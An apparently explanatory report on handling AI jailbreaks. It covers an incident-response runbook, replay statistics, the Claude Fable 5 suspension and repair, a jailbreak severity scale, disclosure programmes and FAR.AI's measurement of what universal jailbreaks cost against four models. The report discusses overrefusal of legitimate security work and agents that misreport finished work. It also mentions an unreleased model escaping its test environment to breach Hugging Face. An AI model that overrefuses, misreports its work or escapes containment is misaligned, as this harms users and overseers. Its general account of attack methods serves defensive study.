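Saving the evidence should take only minutes, because stopping the harm comes next. Microsoft recommends containing an incident while the investigation continues. It aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, look for related cases over the next 24 hours, and take longer to develop a lasting fix. A list of blocked phrases can help in the first hour but is not a permanent solution.

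Turning off one tool is usually better than turning off the whole assistant. In the example, customers can still track their orders while an employee approves refunds. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that companies may shut down more than they need to if they cannot tell how far an incident extends.

The Coalition for Secure AI provides sample playbooks that software can run. Its playbook for prompt injection quarantines a user's session, checks retrieved documents more strictly or takes an agent offline, depending on where the instructions came from, and only then alerts the security operations centre. Automatically quarantining one session is reasonable. Letting a classifier trigger an agent's shutdown is riskier if thousands of customers use that agent, because an attacker could deliberately cause false alarms to take it offline. The playbook's detection step also scans for "known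 adversarial templates", a check that will miss a reworded attack.

### How many replays are enough

An engineer who repairs an ordinary program can often reproduce the fault, install the fix and watch the same input succeed. With a language model, an attack that fails once after a repair might have failed anyway. If it works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

```
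chance of no success in n replays = (1 − p)^n
```

An attack that works 10 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. The highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Replays, all unsuccessful | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
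| 300 | 1.0% |

Suppose the shop's attack worked in 12 of 50 replays before the repair and in none of 50 afterwards. The repair has clearly helped, but the attack might still work about once in 17 attempts. The shop's staff can test the new rule in the payment software like any other program, without hundreds of replays, because it rejects an ineligible refund however the assistant came to request it.

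Replaying the original words also doesn't show whether the repair stops other wordings, so the regression test needs variants that nobody used when making the repair. Some could come from the more than 370,000 prompts Microsoft has published from a prompt injection contest with over 800 participants. But a supplier may have trained its classifier on those prompts, and the classifier would then do better on the test than against new attacks.

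The test includes ordinary customer requests because a repair can cause false refusals. An assistant that rejects every refund request would pass all the attack tests.

### The runbook and existing standards

NIST (2025) finished Revision 3 of SP 800-61, its guide to incident response, in April 2025. The guide follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Much of the work for the first three comes before an incident, when the shop decides who may turn off refunds, lists the assistant's tools and sets up its logs. The table matches the runbook to the other three functions and to the phases in the Coalition's framework.

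| Step | NIST function | Coalition phase | New for language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Detect, respond | Detection and analysis | Partly: text alone can be the harm, and the user may be the victim |
| Save the evidence | Respond | Containment | Partly: the records include prompts, answers and scores |
| Contain | Respond | Containment | Partly: disabling tools is familiar, but tightening a classifier may block ordinary conversations |
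| Replay | Respond | Detection and analysis | Yes: staff measure a success rate |
| Repair | Respond | Eradication | Partly: there may be no single fault to fix |
| Regression test | Recover | Eradication | Yes: staff repeat each case and vary the wording |
| Restore and watch | Recover | Recovery | No, though the watch may need to last longer |
| Review | Identify (improvement) | Post-incident activity | No |

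Most of the runbook would be familiar to a network defender. Microsoft likewise finds that clear ownership, early containment and early escalation apply to AI incidents with little change. It adds that reviewing harmful material for days can affect people's health and judgement, so reviewers may need breaks and support, which standard plans often neglect.

NIST is considering how much new guidance AI requires. In a workshop presentation, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed separate guidance for attacks that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its information, and for harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026) asked in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* which actual incidents would justify changing NIST's 800-61 guide.

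A jailbreak of the support assistant could fall into either category. If a customer uses one to get another customer's address, it is an attack on confidential information. If the customer gets the assistant to write a convincing phishing email, the shop may have leaked no data and its systems may be intact, but the assistant has still helped someone commit fraud. Staff may not know which has happened when the alert arrives, so they need to be able to start the same runbook in both cases.

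## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for every customer for nearly three weeks. The shop in the runbook, by contrast, stopped only automatic refunds and left the rest of its assistant running. Anthropic has described how it repaired Fable 5 in some detail, so the case allows a fairly close comparison between fixing a jailbreak and patching software.

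### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use Mythos 5. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

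The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past the safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

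Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cited a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier.

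### The dispute over severity

The Trump administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details, and by 12 June Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. Outsiders therefore have to judge the jailbreak mostly from Anthropic's account.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others also found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On this evidence, an attacker who jailbroke Fable 5 in this way would have gained nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

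That is a good argument about the outputs in the report, but it leaves out how much help each model got, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the result. A model directed to the right part of a program may find a flaw that it would miss when searching the whole program. The government may also have worried about what else the technique could unlock, which can't be determined by repeating the reported tasks on other models. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

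Anthropic's account also became somewhat less reassuring over time. In its statement of 12 June, it mentioned a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and it did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June. Anthropic still called the case borderline and the work routine defence. Yet a few days later it published a list of restricted uses that includes developing exploits. Fable 5 therefore seems to have done something its safeguards were meant to prevent, even though the result was almost useless to an attacker. People who judge a jailbreak by the type of task will consider this one more serious than people who judge it by what the attacker gains.

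Anthropic also objected to the government's response, arguing that if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, developers could hardly release new models, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Its argument against a general rule is convincing, since a test that every model fails can't identify the dangerous ones. A short pause is easier to defend, because three days after the release of a model with exceptional hacking ability, officials could not easily have known how narrow the jailbreak was.

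### Retraining compared with patching

The new classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report and blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

A software patch, such as the one for GeoServer, removes the cause of a flaw. The classifier leaves Fable 5 able to do what it did for Amazon's researchers, but makes it much less likely that someone will get it to do so. The 99 per cent figure also applies to only one technique, and the detection rate may be much lower for a different technique with the same purpose.

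The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not published how many more. Making a classifier stricter usually causes the system to refuse some legitimate work. A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software without this effect, although patches sometimes break other features.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, anticipated both problems in *Securing AI*, an older report on vulnerabilities in machine learning. It warned that patches would often close a hole only partly and would reduce performance. It also expected responsibility for security to shift from vendors to users. That did not happen with Fable 5, because the model runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. Anthropic could deploy the new classifier for everyone at once, without users installing anything.

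Central deployment is an advantage over much ordinary patching. Log4Shell was a flaw found in November 2021 in Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep logs. About 10 per cent of all digital assets were vulnerable at the time, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*. Apache, which maintains Log4j, released a patch in December but needed several more releases to fix related flaws. Every affected organisation also had to find and update its own copies of Log4j.

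Defenders can update signatures, such as a shared list of file hashes, faster than they can make either kind of repair. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is to retrain a classifier on a few examples, which Peng and colleagues (2024) tested in *Rapid Response*. A language model writes many variations on a jailbreak that defenders have seen, and the defenders train a classifier on those variations. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, their best method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on similar jailbreaks and more than 15 on less similar ones. If 48 per cent of attacks had succeeded beforehand, less than 0.2 per cent of the similar ones and less than 3.2 per cent of the others would succeed afterwards.

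This is much better than a hash, which detects no variations. But protection weakens as attacks become less like the example, and staff still have to train the new classifier and check it for false positives. Developers have since made part of this process routine. For example, Anthropic generates new attacks while training its Constitutional Classifiers, so they cover some variations before anyone reports them.

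Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks, including the time it spent reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It later took several weeks to retrain its biology classifier, when there was no emergency. The retraining was a broader job because Anthropic had to decide which biology questions to allow, rather than block one known technique.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers block some probably harmless requests on purpose, as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

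The margin helps against jailbreaks that lower a classifier's score only slightly. Suppose harmful requests score about 0.9 and a jailbreak lowers any score by 0.2. The harmful requests then score about 0.7, which gets them past a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.3. With the threshold at 0.3, the jailbreak lets through only requests that originally scored between 0.3 and 0.5, most of which were harmless.

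Anthropic calls a jailbreak of this kind minor, and considers every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 by 30 June to be one. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. A wide margin protects much less against these two types, because they lower the score of a clearly harmful request enough to get it through. No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known when Anthropic restored access, and the model's safeguards also held in the tests FAR.AI published in July as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

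In early July Anthropic explained which requests it wants to block. It divides cybersecurity work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies, writing malware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, breaking into accounts, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
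| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The classifiers do not cover fraud without a hacking element, cheating in games or attempts to make Claude reveal its system prompt, though separate classifiers handle some of these. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes monitoring as a third option besides allowing or blocking a request.

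Defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques; professional testers, for example, routinely try to evade security software. Anthropic prohibits these uses anyway because it judges that they help attackers far more than defenders, or could do very serious harm. For high-risk dual use, the benefits to attackers and defenders are more closely balanced, and legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't determine either from a prompt, as was clear from the logs that Cisco Talos studied.

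*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by five properties: how much the request contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how much the request helps defenders, how often legitimate users are likely to make it, and how technically complex it is. The first two concern harm, the next two concern benefit, and technical complexity affects both. Expected frequency is a useful addition to Anthropic's reasoning, because blocking a request that defenders make every day does more harm than blocking one they make once a year.

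Distinguishing flaws that other models can find from those that only Fable 5 can find is sensible in principle but difficult in practice. When a user asks the model to check some code, neither the user nor the classifier can determine in advance whether it contains an obvious mistake or one that only a top expert would notice. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. Some work that Anthropic classed as high-risk in July may therefore count as low-risk now, even though the request and the answer are the same.

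### Defenders' complaints about overblocking

Many users had complained before the suspension that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. David Bianco, who works at Cisco Talos, makes a more general complaint in an August blog post, *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026). The title is his term for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate security work. An analyst whose request is refused has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack, while an attacker can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

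Bianco's main example is the breach at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment. In July, Hugging Face asked a cloud model for forensic help, and it refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, delayed the company's response. Bianco points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting such models and that most organisations could not have switched so easily. He does not name the cloud model, so the refusal is not evidence about Fable 5 in particular.

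Bianco also argues that open models have closed most of the reasoning gap that once made refusals worth tolerating. This supports his advice to keep another model ready, but it also makes the penalty smaller, because a defender who can switch to an equally good model loses little. If Fable 5 is still much better at a task, its refusal hurts defenders more but also keeps valuable help from attackers. Refusals are hardest to justify for tasks that any model can do, which are the tasks in Fable 5's safety margin. Anthropic says it would prefer to allow many of them.

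Campbell and colleagues measured how often three models from 2024 refused defensive requests. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about making systems more secure, 34.3 per cent about analysing malware, 22.7 per cent about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9 per cent about responding to incidents and none about analysing logs. Anthropic now lists most of this work as benign, so its policy for Fable 5 allows defenders considerably more than those models did in practice.

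The classifiers may not follow the policy. Campbell and colleagues also trained a program to predict refusals. It reached an AUC of 0.827, where 0.5 is chance, when it used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning, but only 0.572 when it used just suspicious words and claims of authorisation. The models were therefore probably reacting to the overall meaning of a prompt. A defender's question about how a piece of malware survives a restart means nearly the same thing as an attacker's, so a wide safety margin is likely to catch that sort of question first.

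A person whose question is refused can reword it or look for the answer elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders, which may fail without alerting anyone. For instance, an agent might report that it has secured a server even though the model refused to help with one of the steps.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for accepting so many false positives. Mythos 5, with few safeguards, finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a harmful request that gets through could do a lot of damage. Accepting false positives also let the company offer the model's other abilities to everyone. These are good reasons for caution at launch, but they weaken as competitors catch up and as verified-access programmes let Anthropic tell professional testers from strangers.

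Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse. A team could do this by running the same hundred defensive requests every month, so that it learns about a stricter classifier before an incident.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute in June was difficult to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic's answer, which it has been drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic published an early version in July. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

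| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
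| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak can be high on one and low on the other. A technique that produces many wrong answers has a lower capability gain if only an expert can pick out the right ones, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

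The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were four times as serious, CJS-4 would be 64 times as serious as CJS-1, so a company should not treat four CJS-1 reports as equal to one CJS-4 report.

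Two rules correct problems with simply adding the scores. Under the first, a jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores are. Without this rule, a publicly known jailbreak that works every time and on every subject could get a high total even if it provided only information that a search engine would find.

The second is that the assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Suppose all axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A secret technique that finds one disastrous flaw in widely used software might score 4, 0, 1 and 0, a total of 5. A well-known trick that gives novices a little help might score 1, 4, 4 and 4, a total of 13. The assessor can correct this ranking by raising the first jailbreak's level. Anthropic's other reasons for raising a level include that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon and that it becomes more dangerous in combination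 with others.

The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down a finding after the calculation, but the developer could still give it low scores on the axes. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was about zero, which would make the jailbreak CJS-0. An official who disagreed would have to name something useful that the technique produced and other models couldn't produce. That would have been a more productive argument than the one in June, because both sides could have tested the answer.

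Capability gain depends on which other tools exist, so the level of a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find that flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. If someone gets a current model to do the same thing, the level is zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

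This is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but every score needs a date, and assessors need to agree on what counts as an existing tool. If two companies' models can find the same new flaw only after a jailbreak, each company could cite the other's model as a reason to score its own jailbreak low. Anthropic had a much better comparison in June, when it could say that other models found Amazon's vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

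The model for such a scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. It runs from 0 to 10, and its bands have the same names, from "none" to "critical". An analyst enters how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what permissions it needs, whether a user has to do something, and how much it could harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. A published formula turns these entries into a base score. Log4Shell's base score is 10 however many scanners can detect it, because CVSS rates the flaw and not what somebody gains by finding it. Optional measures can adjust the score when circumstances change, such as when working exploit code appears.

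Experience with CVSS suggests that a common scale will not end disagreements. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database, for example, gave the Copilot flaw of 2025 different scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also looks for lessons in two alternatives: EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which leads to a decision on how urgently to act. A government might find a recommended response more useful than a score. Anthropic has partly supplied one by promising to start mitigation as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

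The CJS scale has no axis for how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. An earlier scheme, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, includes this as one of its main dimensions. The number affects the response because a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models needs ten fixes, and the first company to publish its fix could alert attackers to the weakness in the other nine.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, so the industry seems to be moving towards a common scale.

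The government has been less open about its own standards. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House decided not to publish it. Anthropic has promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. This should make a surprise like the one in June less likely, but other developers and the public still can't read the government's framework.

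### Reporting jailbreaks

On the CJS scale, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets a discoverability score of 0, while a public one gets the full score. Publication therefore makes a jailbreak more severe, which gives companies a good reason to want researchers to stay quiet, at least until the companies have a fix. Companies also have an incentive to avoid embarrassing news, which is a weaker justification for secrecy.

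The NCSC and AISI considered how to handle such reports in September 2025. They distinguished bounty programmes, which pay for reports, from disclosure programmes, and based their advice partly on the NCSC's existing guidance for software flaws, as Professional Security, a trade magazine, describes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the principles:

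- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- Review the safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses found before inviting outsiders.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier.

The two agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity and how companies should cooperate when one attack works on several models.

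At that time, few companies had a policy for such reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 16 per cent of vendors specified which AI problems they would accept reports about. Another 44 per cent did not mention AI, and 39 per cent either rejected AI-related reports or offered no way to submit them. The vendors also focused on technical flaws, whereas most incidents people experienced involved harmful content.

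*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that jailbreak disclosure still works poorly. Rich Barton-Cooper works at the research programme MATS and has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Both would benefit from better treatment of testers, but they know the existing disclosure programmes from experience.

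OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the report against criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds that a jailbreak also works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that a company has a reason to grade jailbreaks of its own models as minor, since it likes to advertise that those models withstood outside testing.

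After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure is why these terms are so much better than those for weapons jailbreaks. Another possible reason is that details of a weapons jailbreak are more dangerous to publish, but that would not justify banning researchers from warning other developers.

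Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It prefers users to report bad answers within its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools and found no way to describe a technique rather than a single answer, or to track a report after submitting it.

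The Fable 5 repair partly supports both sides. Anthropic blocked a specific technique in under three weeks, so reports can lead to quick fixes. Reducing the false positives and deciding what to allow have taken much longer, as Google would expect. But even before it has a permanent fix, a company can use a report to search its logs for the technique, restrict suspicious accounts and warn other developers.

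Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and let an independent expert hear appeals. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. By contrast, researchers who find software flaws often publish technical details once a patch is available. Installing the patch protects a system from that flaw, but a published jailbreak could help someone write a variation that the retrained classifier misses.

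In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish statistics on how long repairs take. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on several models could then report it once instead of looking for a contact at each company. FLARE-AI is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to act on the reports.

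## FAR.AI's test of four companies' safeguards

Counting reported jailbreaks does not show whose safeguards are strongest, because the count depends on how many people looked and where they could send their reports. Network administrators can scan the software on each machine against a list of known flaws to see which patches are missing. No such list exists for jailbreaks, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

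Testers therefore attack a system and measure how often they succeed, or how much time or money a successful attack takes. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, which launched in July 2026 with results for four companies' models, measures the cost in money.

The large differences between the models appeared only under attack. When FAR.AI asked each model 360 harmful questions ten times each without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one question, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15. The industry consortium MLCommons also compares a model's safety in ordinary use with its safety under attack, using a measure called the "Resilience Gap", which it describes in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*.

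### How the test worked

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. They adapted the published prompts instead of copying them, because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. An attack usually combines several techniques, and the 67 allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tested 1,500 of them. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer chose the other 500.

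The 360 requests cover five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, and cyberattacks. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half ask for technical details that have few legitimate uses, without mentioning a purpose. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages for each model and subject:

1. They tried the attack on eight requests and kept it if at least four worked.
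2. They tried it on 24 other requests and kept it if at least half worked.
3. They ran it on all 72 requests in the subject and counted it as a universal jailbreak if at least 54 worked, or 75 per cent.

An attack that works three quarters of the time has about a 97 per cent chance of passing the first stage, so testing in stages saves a lot of money and discards few good attacks. A "universal" attack here is one that works across a single subject, so these counts aren't comparable with those from Anthropic's bug bounties.

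Another language model graded the answers. It checked whether each answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. When the researchers graded 600 answers by hand, they found that the model had counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. If it misses successes evenly, an attack that works on 90 per cent of requests will score about 69 per cent and fall below the bar for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks. All the successful attacks in the hand-graded sample were on Grok and Gemini models, so the miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown.

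The conditions were nearly the same for all four models, except that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used less reasoning effort than the others in the first stage. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this should have made those two easier to break.

### Which models broke

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
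|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The two older models from Anthropic and OpenAI that FAR.AI tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none.

Grok's and Gemini's safeguards were much stronger in biology than in other subjects, and random search found no universal jailbreak for either in biology. With no jailbreak in use, both systems rejected more than 80 per cent of biology requests before the model generated anything, but none of the cyberattack requests. Both companies can evidently build an effective filter and have applied it mainly to biology. In the same test, Anthropic's system rejected every request in all five subjects before generation. OpenAI's rejected fewer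 than 3 per cent of the chemical requests at that stage, but no universal jailbreak worked on it in that subject, so its other layers must have blocked the attacks.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI offers two explanations in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Developers started with biology, and safeguards take about a year to mature. Harmful biology is also easier to separate from harmless work than harmful chemistry is, because chemical manufacturing has many legitimate uses.

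### What the price means

The $58 for Grok is the money FAR.AI spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of the first:

```
cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried × redundancy
attempts per attack = 8 + s × (103 − 8)
```

Here s is the share of attacks that pass a quick test on eight requests, and 103 is the number of requests needed to confirm that an attack is reliable. Redundancy is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and higher if many are variations on one idea. As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs $0.10, a tenth of attacks pass the quick test, one attack in 50 is universal and redundancy is 2. The cost is then 0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $175. Without the quick test, it would be $1,030.

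By this method, the first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject and excluding biology. Almost anyone could afford these amounts. FAR.AI's headline that both models "broke for under $300" is true of the average cost but not of the first jailbreak of Gemini.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 3 in 1,000 random attacks worked, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of containing no successful ones. FAR.AI can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, and that an attacker would have to try more than about 330 attacks on average. The bound depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, so ten times as many failures would have raised it about tenfold without any change to the model.

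The price covers only what the developer charges for using the model, not the attacker's time, the cost of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's, or any accounts lost to bans. Gleave considers bans currently weak because resellers supply new accounts cheaply, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. With a $100 deposit, an attacker who lost 20 accounts would pay $2,000, far more than the current cost of breaking Grok.

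However, the price may overstate what a skilled attacker would have to pay. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one subject, so someone with similar judgement would usually need only one or two tries.

FAR.AI also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Gleave cites a study in which jailbreaks lowered a model's accuracy by up to 92 per cent. Newer models seem to lose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol solved 83 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with one jailbreak, when the safeguards did not block it, and 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak.

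### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily discovered version of the tested attacks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard does not require a particular design, but FAR.AI recommends defences that other developers already run:

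- monitors that read the model's reasoning, where a harmful plan may be visible even if the final answer is disguised
- classifiers that read the model's activations
- separate filters for inputs and outputs, which should also understand common codes, text in images and earlier parts of the conversation
- training that makes the model put the developer's instructions above the user's.

If Gleave could have only one layer of defence, he would choose a monitor that reads the whole exchange, including the model's reasoning, because a jailbroken model usually still writes out what it is about to do. He is more cautious about activation probes because they may make several defences depend on the same signals, although Anthropic's probe worked well alongside a text classifier.

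Because other companies already use these defences, a developer that fails the standard cannot easily claim that the problem is unsolved. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard. However, a developer could pass by training its safeguards on the tested techniques, without becoming much better at stopping other attacks. FAR.AI withholds details of the successful attacks and plans to revise the standard, which should reduce this risk.

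All 360 requests were harmful, so the test also does not penalise false refusals. Fable 5 once treated Gleave's question about how sake is fermented as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. A buyer should check the false refusal rate as well as the leaderboard.

### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. Some included a follow-up message, but none adapted to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them against every model and request would have cost too much, although they expect such attacks to work better against the strongest models.

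According to OpenAI, AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. Unlike a real attacker, they could see the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before releasing the model on 9 July, and FAR.AI tested it the following week. AISI's and FAR.AI's results are therefore compatible, but AISI expects more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

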